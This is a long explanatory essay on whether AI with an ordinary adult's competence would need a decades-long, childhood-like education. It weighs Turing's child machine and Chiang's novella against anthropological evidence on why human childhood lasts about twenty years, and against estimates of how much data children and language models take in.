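# Why human development takes decades, and what this suggests about building AI with comparable competence

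## What is the argument from childhood to AI?

Humans take about twenty years to become competent adults. They spend those years moving about, handling things, making mistakes and living among other people. Some writers infer from this that artificial intelligence (AI) with an adult's competence will be slow and hard to build, because it too will have to learn by acting in the world and seeing what happens.

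The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that engineers build a childlike machine and educate it. The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang stated the argument more bluntly in a 2010 novella. Since then, AI models have learned to write, program and do mathematics through training that looks little like a childhood, and the argument has returned as a question about why these models need so much more data than people do.

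### What "comparable competence" means

The standard here is what an ordinary twenty-year-old can do. They can talk with strangers, follow instructions that leave much unstated, notice when a joke has gone down badly, and cook in a kitchen they have never seen. They know roughly whom to trust, when a plan is going wrong and when to ask for help. Within months, they can also learn a new job in a warehouse, a nursery school or an insurance office well enough to earn their wages.

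This standard is modest in that it requires no special talent, and AI models already outdo nearly every twenty-year-old at mathematics and programming. But it does require a broad range of abilities, including manual skill, and the ability to learn new tasks without a team of engineers preparing the training. A machine might also meet the standard in language years before it does in manual skill, so there may be more than one answer to how long it will take.

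### How a current model learns

Today's language models acquire their abilities in stages, in much the same order across developers. A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi describes the whole sequence in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models that it built and released with their training data.

What learns is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, about 375 billion of them in the team's largest model. The first and largest stage is pretraining. A computer feeds the network a huge body of text in the form of tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The computer compares this forecast with the token that really follows, then shifts the parameters slightly so that the real one would have had a higher probability. In symbols, which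 the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, training maximises the average over the text of

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the bar means "given everything before it". A forecast that gave the true token a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.1 on this scale, and one that gave it 0.001 loses about 7. No teacher marks the answers. The text itself supplies a right answer at every single token, and so developers can use as much text as they can find or make.

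The Abu Dhabi team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and four of the smaller ones on about 22 trillion. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, meaning generated by software. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words.

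Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, and later stages teach it to do things. Developers show it worked examples to imitate, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The model acts in an environment, such as a walled-off computer, a search engine or a simulated customer. A verifier, often a program, scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this usually takes hundreds to thousands of rollouts, or complete attempts, for a single task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He adds that the model must already have some chance of getting the task right, or there will be no successful attempts to reinforce.

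This training follows a very different timeline from human development. For its largest model, the Abu Dhabi team ran reinforcement learning on five specialist versions in parallel, one each for search, office work, software tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. This stage took 4.7 days of running time. Unlike five people trained separately, the five versions could then be combined into one. Merging their parameters took a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained.

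Two terms help compare such a learner with a person. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A prior is what the learner assumes or knows before it meets the task, whether from evolution, design or earlier learning. A strong prior is easy to mistake for sample efficiency. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about twenty hours of practice. But the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching objects move, judging distances and guessing what other people are about to do, so the measured efficiency depends on whether those years are counted. Samuel Knoche, who has written on the same comparison, uses machine learning terms to describe people as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Fine-tuning a model means giving it a short round of additional training on a particular task.

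Patel counts from birth and still finds that people learn far more efficiently, since leading models read close to a million times more language than a person meets while growing up. His point about skills learned later applies more directly to the twenty-year-old in a new job. He says an educated adult does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers employ hundreds of human experts or more to write example solutions and marking schemes for each new skill, even though the model has already finished its general training.

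### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) came to the idea of a child machine partly by arithmetic. He was asking how to program a computer to pass for a human in written conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish it if they discarded nothing, so Turing thought a faster method was desirable.

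Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. So instead of programming an adult mind, one could program a child's and educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He expected the first attempts to fail. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to natural selection, but hoped that the experimenter's intelligence would make it faster.

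Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He gave no evidence for this estimate, which was a provisional figure for planning. He also didn't say how many years the work would take, though he noted that the parts of a computer already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

Turing thought the machine could do without parts of a normal upbringing. It would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but he didn't think this mattered much, because Helen Keller, the American writer, had lost her sight and hearing in infancy and still became highly educated. He thought the pupil did need some way to communicate with its teacher in both directions. He also doubted that rewards and punishments could teach much by themselves, since the amount of information they give a pupil can't exceed their number. A child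 who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finding it. Most of the teaching would have to come through language, with rewards as a supplement. Current AI training is roughly similar, since nearly all the information arrives as text and the rewards come late.

### Chiang's twenty years

Sixty years later Chiang (2010), in *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, imagined what the schooling would be like for the people doing it. In the novella, a company called Blue Gamma breeds "digients", digital creatures with virtual bodies, and sells them as pets for customers to raise. A new digient knows almost nothing. It needs a few months of its own time to learn to make sense of what it sees, move its limbs and expect solid objects to behave like solid objects. The company runs this stage at high speed, so it takes about a week.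 It then slows the digients down to real time, because they have to learn language and social life from human trainers, who can't be sped up.

Near the end, Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper who has spent years raising a digient named Jax, tries to interest a software firm in the breed. The firm wants ease in dealing with the real world, creativity with new problems and judgement fit for important decisions. Ana reflects that Jax acquired all of these by living. She concludes that the common sense gained from twenty years of experience takes twenty years to produce, and that no one could assemble an equal stock of rules of thumb any sooner, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". In computing, to compress a file is to replace it with something shorter from which a program can rebuild it. Some files have no shorter version, and Ana claims that a life is like one of them.

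She is a fictional character, and the story contains no proof, but Chiang has defended much of the idea himself. He told Boing Boing in 2010 that it takes years to turn a human being into a useful employee, and that the more useful the employee, the longer it takes. Fiction about AI usually skips this process, and the machine is ready to serve as soon as someone switches it on. Chiang called that a second miracle, on top of the technical one of building software as capable as a brain. He conceded that once someone has trained one AI, it may be possible to copy it, so perhaps only the first has to go through the process. He also conceded that a virtual body in a virtual world ought to work as well as a physical one if the simulation is detailed enough.

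An AI with a long upbringing also faces a problem that no child does, because its software may become obsolete before the upbringing is finished. Chiang told James Yeh, in *An Interview with Ted Chiang*, that he had wanted to write about the mismatch between how long it takes to raise someone and how quickly software goes out of date. In the novella, the digients' platform becomes obsolete before they have grown up.

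### The argument in four claims

Turing and Chiang agree on less than they seem to, and later writers pick different parts from each. Put in full, the argument needs four claims:

1. Childhood is long because adult competence needs that much experience.
2. The experience has to be bodily and social: it comes from moving and acting, and from living among other people.
3. An AI would need equivalent experience to reach the same competence.
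4. Better learning algorithms could not remove the need for that experience, or the wait for it.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. If childhood lasts twenty years for some reason other than learning, such as the time a body takes to grow, we can't use its length to estimate how much practice competence takes. An AI might still need an enormous amount of experience, but we would have no measurement of that amount from this argument.

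The claim that a learner needs a body and other people combines two claims that can be held separately. Turing proposed teaching a machine that had no legs. Chiang thinks both a body and people are needed, though he would accept a simulated body. Someone could also believe that growing up consists of twenty years of necessary learning, but that a pupil could get most of it from books and recordings.

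The argument from people to machines depends on what "equivalent" means, which could be the same number of hours, the same kinds of event, or first-hand experience rather than other people's reports. A language model has read more accounts of raising children, losing jobs and mending bicycles than anyone could live through, but it has done none of these things, and much of the dispute is about whether reading counts. The starting point is also disputed, because a machine may begin with a poorer prior than a newborn's or, after pretraining, a much richer one in some subjects. A project that needs vast experience may still be practical. Patel thinks developers can be extremely wasteful, because a model that has learned a job once can then do it in billions of sessions.

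The claim about algorithms combines how many hours of experience a learner needs, E, with how many hours of experience it gains per hour on the clock, r. The time to competence is E/r. Twenty years at sixteen waking hours a day comes to about 117,000 hours, and for a child r can never exceed one. Greater sample efficiency reduces E. Running the learner faster increases r, as Blue Gamma does in the digients' first week, and so does pooling what many copies learn, as long as the lessons do not have to come in order. If experience is incompressible in the computing sense, that would set a minimum only for E, just as an incompressible file can still arrive quickly over a fast connection. A wait of twenty years also requires that r cannot rise much above one, because people, bodies and consequences move at their own pace. Writers on AI disagree about how much of what an adult knows is limited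 in this way. Ana herself tells the software firm that once there are enough digients to bring each other up, their owners could run the whole society at high speed, but although she has practised this pitch many times, she is far from confident that it is true.

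## Why do humans take about twenty years to grow up?

Learning is only one of several explanations researchers give for the length of human childhood. Others are based on the length of human life, the energy a large brain needs, or the work children do for their families. Most of the evidence comes from foragers, people who live largely by hunting and gathering wild food, as all humans did for nearly all of their history. Researchers can measure foragers' competence at any age simply by weighing the food they obtain.

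### The human and chimpanzee timetables

In *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (2000), Kaplan, Hill and colleagues compared wild chimpanzees with four forager peoples: the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela, the Hadza of Tanzania and the !Kung of the Kalahari. The forager women had their first child at 19.7 years on average, and the chimpanzees at 14.3. The researchers estimate that the human juvenile period is 1.4 times as long as the chimpanzee's. Adult life differs more, since at age 15 a forager can expect to live another 39 years and a chimpanzee another 15.

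These figures limit how much learning can explain. Adult chimpanzees know far less than adult humans, but chimpanzees still take 14 years to grow up, so most of the twenty years is not specifically human. Humans take between five and six years longer. The difference is about eight years if we count from weaning, because forager mothers wean their children at about two and a half and chimpanzee mothers at about five.

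Human children also grow in an unusual pattern. Until the age of five they put on weight faster than young chimpanzees do, and then they slow down. Biologists describe the growth of mammals with the equation

dw/dt = A w^0.75,

where w is body weight, t is time in years and A is a growth constant. For most mammals A is about 1, and for primates it averages about 0.4. For forager children between five and ten it is about 0.2, or half the usual primate rate. The body then catches up in adolescence.

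A young chimpanzee finds nearly all its own food once it is weaned. In the three forager societies for which Kaplan and colleagues had food records, no children produced as much as they ate until their mid to late teens. By 15, they had eaten over a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives but had obtained less than 5% of the food they could expect to obtain. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* describes !Kung women who have their first child at about 19 and whose families still help feed them in their mid-twenties.

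### Why evolution might favour a long childhood

Kaplan and colleagues explain the years of feeding children as an investment. Humans specialise in foods that are rich but hard to get, such as large game. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* (Lew-Levy and Boyette, 2018) cites an estimate that foragers get 60% of their calories from such foods and chimpanzees 2%. Getting these foods takes strength, coordination, skill and knowledge, which the theory calls embodied capital. Children spend years building it up while producing little food, and as adults they make up for this by producing a surplus that feeds the next generation. Because the surplus comes late, evolution favours people who live long enough to produce it, and a longer adult life makes a longer preparation worthwhile.

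The embodied capital theory is the closest to claim 1, that childhood is long because adult competence needs that much experience. It differs in that embodied capital also includes strength. If a boy can't draw a heavy bow until he is sixteen, his growth is part of the investment under this theory, even though practice couldn't have made him grow up faster.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also thinks that childhood is for learning, but of a different kind. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) starts from a problem in computer science. A diner can exploit what they know by going back to a reliably good restaurant, or explore by trying a new one, which may be worse but will teach them something. It is generally better to explore first, because a learner knows least at the start and has the most time left to use what it finds out.

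A learner who makes only small improvements to a theory may miss a much better one, just as a walker who always goes uphill may end up on a small hill with a mountain in the distance. One remedy, called simulated annealing, is to begin with large, fairly random jumps and make them smaller over time. Gopnik proposes that childhood is the period of large jumps. Because adults feed and protect them, children can try things that don't work.

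Her evidence is a set of tasks on which small children do better than adults. In one, participants had to start a machine that lit up and played music when the right blocks were on it. Some had first seen single blocks start the machine, and others had seen that it took a combination, which both children and adults considered less likely. Everyone then saw an ambiguous pattern with new blocks. Children and adults did equally well when the single-block rule fitted what they had seen, but children were much better at applying the combination rule. In another task, some blocks earned rewards and others led to losses. For example, the blocks that led to losses might be both black and striped. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never learned that the plain black ones were safe. Preschoolers kept trying all of them and worked out the rule.

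Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better than children in the laboratory, and that children are worse at making useful new tools. Her account gives a reason for some protected period, but not for one that lasts twenty years. She says the greatest advances in learning come before about age five. On a task about why people act as they do, six-year-olds already showed the same bias as adults, although adolescents were again as flexible as preschoolers.

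Explanations based on lifespan give learning a much smaller role. The biologist Eric Charnov found that across species, age at first birth varies regularly with total lifespan. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) recounts how some researchers infer that human childhood is long simply because human life is. An animal likely to die soon does best to breed early, while one likely to survive can keep growing and breed later, when its larger size lets it raise more young. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues add a reason why humans live so long. A grandmother who feeds her daughter's children lets the daughter have another baby sooner, so families with long-lived women leave more descendants. On this view, children learn a great deal while they grow, but evolution did not lengthen childhood for the sake of learning.

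Kaplan and colleagues' figures don't fit Charnov's rule exactly. Adult life is 2.5 times as long in humans as in chimpanzees, but the juvenile period is only 1.4 times as long. This is weak evidence against the rule, though, because Kaplan and colleagues say epidemics may have made wild chimpanzees' lives look shorter than they naturally are.

The anthropologists Karen Kramer and Peter Ellison proposed a pooled energy model, in which children are useful while they are still growing. They collect foods that suit their size and, in effect, exchange them for foods that only adults can get. Kramer found that the children of Maya maize farmers produce more than they consume for several years before they start families. Forager children can also produce more food than the early records suggested. *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* (Lew-Levy, Ringen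 and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hadza children regularly produce 25–50% of their daily calorie needs, and Pretelli and colleagues mention a six-year-old who gathered 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day. Records that count only the food brought back to camp miss what the children ate on the way.

Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, estimated the size of these contributions by simulating a forager population under 972 combinations of assumptions about how fast people acquire skill, how much strength matters and how much adults produce. On average, people under twenty produced 60% of the energy they used. The population could feed itself without their contributions only when adults produced at the highest level. Hagen points out that the simulation can't be used to decide between the rival accounts, because the results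 are the same whether the surplus comes from parents, grandmothers or the whole camp. But it does make it harder to see childhood as purely a period of investment.

### Do lost years of practice matter?

If children need all those years for practice, then those who miss some of them should fall behind. The anthropologists Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested this among the Hadza in a study published in 2002, paying people to dig for tubers and shoot arrows at a target. Children who had spent years away at boarding school dug and shot as well as those who had lived in the bush all their lives. Men also dug no less efficiently than women, although Hadza women dig far more often.

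This is the most direct evidence against the idea that practice sets the length of childhood, because it separates age from experience. But it is narrow, since a contest at a known spot doesn't test whether someone can find the tubers or follow a wounded animal. Blurton Jones and Marlowe accepted that some untested skill might suffer badly from a few lost years. In Botswana, the anthropologist John Bock found that both age and experience mattered for chopping wood, cracking nuts and pounding grain. Older children did better than younger ones with the same experience, and among children of the same age, those with more experience did better.

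On Mer, an island in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea, children fish and collect shellfish on the reef. *Constraints of knowing or constraints of growing* (Bliege Bird and Bird, 2002) found that they reach adult efficiency sooner at fishing than at collecting shellfish, probably because collecting depends more on size and strength. Children also pick up poorer shellfish than adults do. A companion paper, *Children on the reef* (Bird and Bliege Bird, 2002), traced this difference to walking speed. Children walk more slowly, so they come across fewer good shellfish in an hour and do better by taking some that an adult would leave. Neither study measured what the children knew, so we can't rule out that knowledge mattered as well.

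Pretelli, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2023), in *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania*, tested the ecological knowledge of 93 people on Pemba, an island off the Tanzanian coast. Nearly all were aged 5 to 26. The researchers asked them to list local creatures, answer 50 questions and identify organisms in 27 pictures. They also measured height and grip strength, and followed 370 foraging trips. Ten-year-olds collecting shellfish already brought in about 80% of the maximum, while boys of the same age setting snares had reached only about 30% of the best success rate. Taller people collected more shellfish, but people who knew more did no better at either task, and may have done slightly worse.

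The result for snares is shaky, since only 31 of the 724 snares caught anything. Knowledge may also have mattered in ways that comparing individuals can't detect. People on Pemba nearly always forage in groups, and the boys discuss where to put each snare. Tide height strongly affected the shellfish catch, but only one person in a party has to know when the lowest tide is due. A child in such a group can be productive without having learned everything the group needs to know.

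### The age at which foragers are at their best

Hunting is the strongest case for a long apprenticeship. ASU News' *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020) describes earlier work by the anthropologist Kim Hill and his colleagues, in which hunters brought in the most meat almost twenty years after their bodies were strongest. If strength were all that mattered, their output would have peaked much earlier.

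A larger body of data makes the apprenticeship look shorter. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) combined about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. They fitted a curve in which skill rises with age and later declines, and let it vary by site and by hunter. The average hunter peaked at 33, but he already had 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and didn't drop below that level until after 56. The average age at peak skill ranged from about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

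The 89% figure calls for some caution because, as Pretelli and colleagues point out, only 7% of the observations came from people under twenty, and 0.2% from children under ten, so the early part of the curve depends heavily on the model. The Ache alone supplied more than 14,000 of the records. For most hunters, the researchers knew only their age. Koster and colleagues note that 33 is near the age when both strength and ecological knowledge level off, so even a late peak doesn't show whether a lack of strength or a lack of knowledge limited the younger hunters.

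To cover the earlier years, Pretelli and colleagues gathered published records for 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies. The average child got about 20% as much food at five as at twenty, and about 50% as much at ten. Children became good at gathering fruit early. They improved more slowly at digging tubers and hunting game, and were still getting better at both as they entered adulthood. This difference is predicted by embodied capital theory, which holds that a long preparation is worthwhile because some foods are hard to get.

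A slow rise in the amount of food doesn't have to mean slow learning, however. In the model that Pretelli and colleagues used, a parameter η controls how strongly the amount of food depends on skill. As a simplified illustration, suppose that

food obtained ∝ skill^η.

A child with half an adult's skill would then get about 71% of an adult's return from a food for which η is 0.5, but only 25% if η is 2. Pretelli and colleagues estimated that η was probably higher for tubers and game than for fruit, and this difference explained the different curves better than differences in when children acquire the skill. So a ten-year-old may catch little partly because hunting gives poor returns to anyone with only half an adult's skill. "Skill" in this model includes everything about a person that affects the return, including height and strength, and the researchers say that children acquire it through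 an unknown combination of learning and growing.

Children's play is another kind of evidence that some tasks need long practice. Lew-Levy and Boyette describe a study by Bock and a colleague in Botswana, where girls stopped pretending to pound grain at about eight and began to do it for real, while boys kept playing target games until about twelve. Hunting takes more knowledge than pounding grain, though not necessarily more strength, so the longer period of play suggests that it needs more practice. Lew-Levy and Boyette then observed 50 Aka and 48 Ngandu children in the Central African Republic. These children worked more than they played at simple tasks. The researchers had expected them to play more than they worked at complex tasks, but the children did not.

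### Brain energy and slow neurons

A child's body has limits that practice can't remove. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa et al., 2014) used brain scans to estimate how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, people use from birth to adulthood. The brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, as PsyPost reported. At that peak, the brain's demand equals 66% of the energy the body uses at rest, or 43% of all the energy the child needs in a day. Researchers had thought the burden was greatest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body.

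Body growth is slowest at the same age. Kuzawa and colleagues found that from then until puberty, growth speeds up in proportion to the fall in the brain's energy demand. This supports the idea that the brain uses so much of a child's limited energy that body growth is delayed. *A model for brain life history evolution* calculates the best way for a growing person to divide energy between brain and body, and it produces a similar pattern. In the model, the body grows slowly while the brain is growing and its upkeep is rising, then has a growth spurt once all spare energy can go to tissue that needs less energy to maintain. The brain presumably uses some of its energy for learning, so the energy and learning explanations overlap.

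Human neurons are also slow to mature. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers transplanted human neurons into mouse brains. The human cells took nine months to develop adult forms and connections, while mouse cells in the same position took four weeks. The human cells kept their own pace inside a brain that was maturing much faster.

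To find out what sets this pace, Ciceri and colleagues grew human neurons from stem cells so that nearly all of them formed at the same time, then followed them for about a hundred days. As the neurons matured, they gradually lost certain proteins that control which genes a cell can use. The team disabled 21 genes, most of which encode proteins of this kind, and in 12 cases the neurons showed stronger, more mature activity earlier than usual. Briefly blocking some of the proteins in the cells that give rise to neurons also made the neurons that formed later mature faster. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* reports that a mixture of drugs can speed up the process too.

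Cells in a dish don't have a child's experiences, so the time a child needs to gain experience can't explain why these cells mature slowly. But the experiments cover months, and a human brain keeps forming and refining connections for years. Activity in the surrounding network also affects how neurons develop. Slow maturation might itself be an adaptation for learning, if a brain that matures late stays easier to change.

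### How much of the twenty years is learning?

Claim 1 can be about evolution or about an individual child. As a claim about evolution, it may be partly right. Children improve more slowly at the hardest kinds of foraging than at easier ones, as embodied capital theory predicts, and Gopnik's experiments suggest that young minds are especially good at some kinds of discovery. But long lives, grandmothers and the usefulness of children's work could also have favoured a long childhood, and the evidence doesn't rule out any of these causes or a combination of them.

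The claim is much weaker for an individual child. A ten-year-old with an adult's hours of practice would still have short legs, weak arms and an unfinished brain. The Hadza children who went to boarding school lost years of practice, with no measurable effect on their digging or archery. No study has measured how much of the twenty years is due to learning and how much to growth. Size, strength and knowledge all increase with age, so records of age and output can't separate their effects.

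How long learning takes also depends on the skill. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills*, a review by Lew-Levy and colleagues, answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether it takes twenty years to learn to hunt and gather. By the end of late childhood, many forager children can make simple tools, gather plants, hunt small animals and judge which foods are worth their time. They learn to hunt big game and make complex tools much later. Tsimane hunters in Bolivia find signs of game most often in their mid-twenties but make the most kills at 39.

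Competent adults also have to do more than get food. The amount of shellfish someone gathers doesn't show whether they can settle a quarrel or tell when someone is lying, and these abilities may take longer to learn than foraging.

So for a learner that starts with a human brain and body, the 117,000 waking hours in twenty years are closer to an upper limit on the experience that competence requires. Ordinary people are competent at twenty, so that much experience is evidently enough, and many everyday tasks seem to need much less. Learning clearly continues after people are fully grown only for the most demanding skills, such as hunting large game.

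## How much does a child take in, compared with an AI model?

Those 117,000 hours are hard to compare with a model's training data, which is measured in tokens. Writers have converted both into words, bytes or bits, with enormously different results. Patel estimates that the model takes in close to a million times as much as the child, while by another count a four-year-old has already taken in fifty times as much as the model.

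### Counting words

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. People are awake for roughly 100,000 hours before they turn eighteen, which gives

2,000 words × 100,000 hours = 200 million words.

Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years comes to about 105,000 hours, but young children sleep more than eight hours a day, so the true total is probably nearer 90,000.

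Patel compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models. The difference is a million-fold only towards the top of that range. The gap is smaller for models whose developers have published the size of their training data. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, converted to words, are about 125,000 times a person's 200 million words. The Abu Dhabi team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, which is about 57,000 times the person's total after the same conversion.

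*Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis* (Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues, 2017) used software to estimate how many words an hour adults spoke near children aged 2 to 48 months, based on 3,213 twelve-hour recordings. Two later papers extrapolate from this study. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Knoche, 2026) arrives at tens of millions of words by age twelve, and *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) arrives at between 100 million and a billion by thirteen. A billion can't be right, because the child would have to take in about 275 words every waking minute, which is faster than adults read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) puts adult reading speed at 238 words a minute, and gives its own range of 30 million to 400 million words by age twenty.

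*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate for the first three years. It uses hand-transcribed recordings from two American studies, in which 42 children heard an average of 1,537 words an hour from adults. At twelve waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by the third birthday. In four other sets of recordings, Frank found no clear change in the rate between 8 and 36 months of age. If the rate stayed the same until age eighteen, the total would be about 121 million words, not counting reading or talk with other children. This extrapolates fifteen years past the measurements, but it makes Patel's 200 million look reasonable.

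The number of words children hear varies widely between families. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports that recordings of 84 two-year-olds contained between 4,228 and 34,418 adult words a day, with an average of 17,267. Gilkerson and colleagues found that children in poorer homes heard fewer words on average, though families of similar status also differed widely. Frank estimates that young children in general hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month. At that rate, a child would hear 22 million to 216 million words over eighteen years. DeepSeek's corpus is still more than 100,000 times the larger figure. The American averages may not hold in cultures where adults seldom speak to small children, but the gap would be wider for children who hear less.

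### Counting what the eyes send

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared a model's text with a four-year-old's vision. The calculation appears in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes a second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

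Someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the text. Yet on these figures, the child's eyes have already delivered 57 times as many bytes as the text contains. Under the same assumptions, the ratio rises to about 170 by age twelve.

LeCun got his figure of 20 million bytes a second by multiplying the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves by 10 bytes a second each. Knoche replaced this guess with a measurement. In 2006 Koch and colleagues recorded from seven types of guinea-pig ganglion cell, the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. According to Xie and Alanwar, the results implied about 875,000 bits a second for the whole guinea-pig retina and about 10 million for a human one, which has around a million of these cells. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, compared with the 80 bits (10 bytes) LeCun had assumed. Other recordings give rates of the same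 order. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, and between 2 and 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light.

LeCun's figure is closer to the most that the nerve could carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put that limit at about 100 million bits a second for each eye, assuming that strong stimulation makes every fibre fire 50 times a second and that each firing carries 2 bits. LeCun's assumption works out at 80 million, so he in effect assumed that a child's optic nerve runs near full capacity for every waking second.

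Knoche also revised the visual estimate by counting the second eye as adding only 20%, because the two eyes see largely the same scene. He allowed for older children being awake longer too, which gives about 200 million waking seconds by age twelve. For text, he used 40 trillion tokens, the size of the largest published training sets he found.

The last step concerns how to measure text. A computer can store a token in 2 bytes, or 16 bits, but readers can partly predict each token from the ones before it, so it tells them less than that. Information theorists call the average amount of real news in a message its entropy. For English it is about 1 bit per character, or 4 bits per token. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these ratios at age twelve:

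| Assumptions | Vision | Text | Vision ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's, extended to age twelve | 3,450 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 170 |
| 40 trillion tokens of text | 3,450 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 43 |
| Measured output of the retina | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 4 |
| Text counted by entropy | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 15 |

Knoche counts four times as many tokens of text as LeCun but a quarter as many bits per token, so these two differences cancel out. Nearly all of the fall from 170 to 15 comes from the retina estimate.

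The figure of 15 is still biased in the child's favour, because Knoche removed the predictable part of the text but only some of it from the vision. A child sees the same kitchen every morning, and the retina sends it to the brain again each time. Knoche acknowledges that his total includes this repetition. He also suggests that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might double the child's intake. That seems high compared with older estimates that Xie and Alanwar reproduce, in which touch carries a tenth as much as vision, and hearing and smell a hundredth. But they note that no modern estimate exists for touch as a whole.

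In a comment on Knoche's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a fair comparison must also count the pictures leading models train on, and must include blind and deafblind people, who grow up to be just as competent. He guessed that the pictures would add a lot of data, but gave no figure.

LeCun's own figures have also shifted since then, from a fifty-fold surplus for the child at age four to rough equality. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has seen about the same amount. The measured retinal rate over 16,000 hours gives a similar figure, 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

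Patel, by contrast, estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting everything seen, heard and felt. That is still far below what a leading model reads. He doesn't explain how he reached this figure, but spread over 100,000 hours it comes to between about 30 and a few thousand tokens a second. Knoche's retinal rate, at 4 bits a token, would be 3 million a second. A token has no fixed size outside text, so the total depends on how finely we divide a scene.

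### Counting what people act on

Zheng and Meister arrive at a far smaller number for people by asking how much information they use. An expert typist copies about 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, that makes

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

Other activities give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who recalled 1,467 binary digits after studying them for five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. Reading and recognising objects are faster, at roughly 30 to 50 bits a second, but every rate on Zheng and Meister's list is far below the millions of bits that leave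 the eye each second.

At 10 bits a second, a person would take in about 530 megabytes over the 117,000 waking hours of their first twenty years. Zheng and Meister calculate that even a person who memorised at this rate day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

The rate is low partly because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains, it includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Xie and Alanwar report that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Leaving out movement control matters here because the standard for competence includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which depends on it.

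Zheng and Meister considered whether the brain might absorb much more without our noticing. They discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the visual parts of their brains partly rewired to match. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning that restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good argument about simple statistics such as the angles of edges, but a child also learns what an annoyed face looks like and how milk behaves in a tilted cup. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could be larger than they allow, but say that no one has convincingly proposed how.

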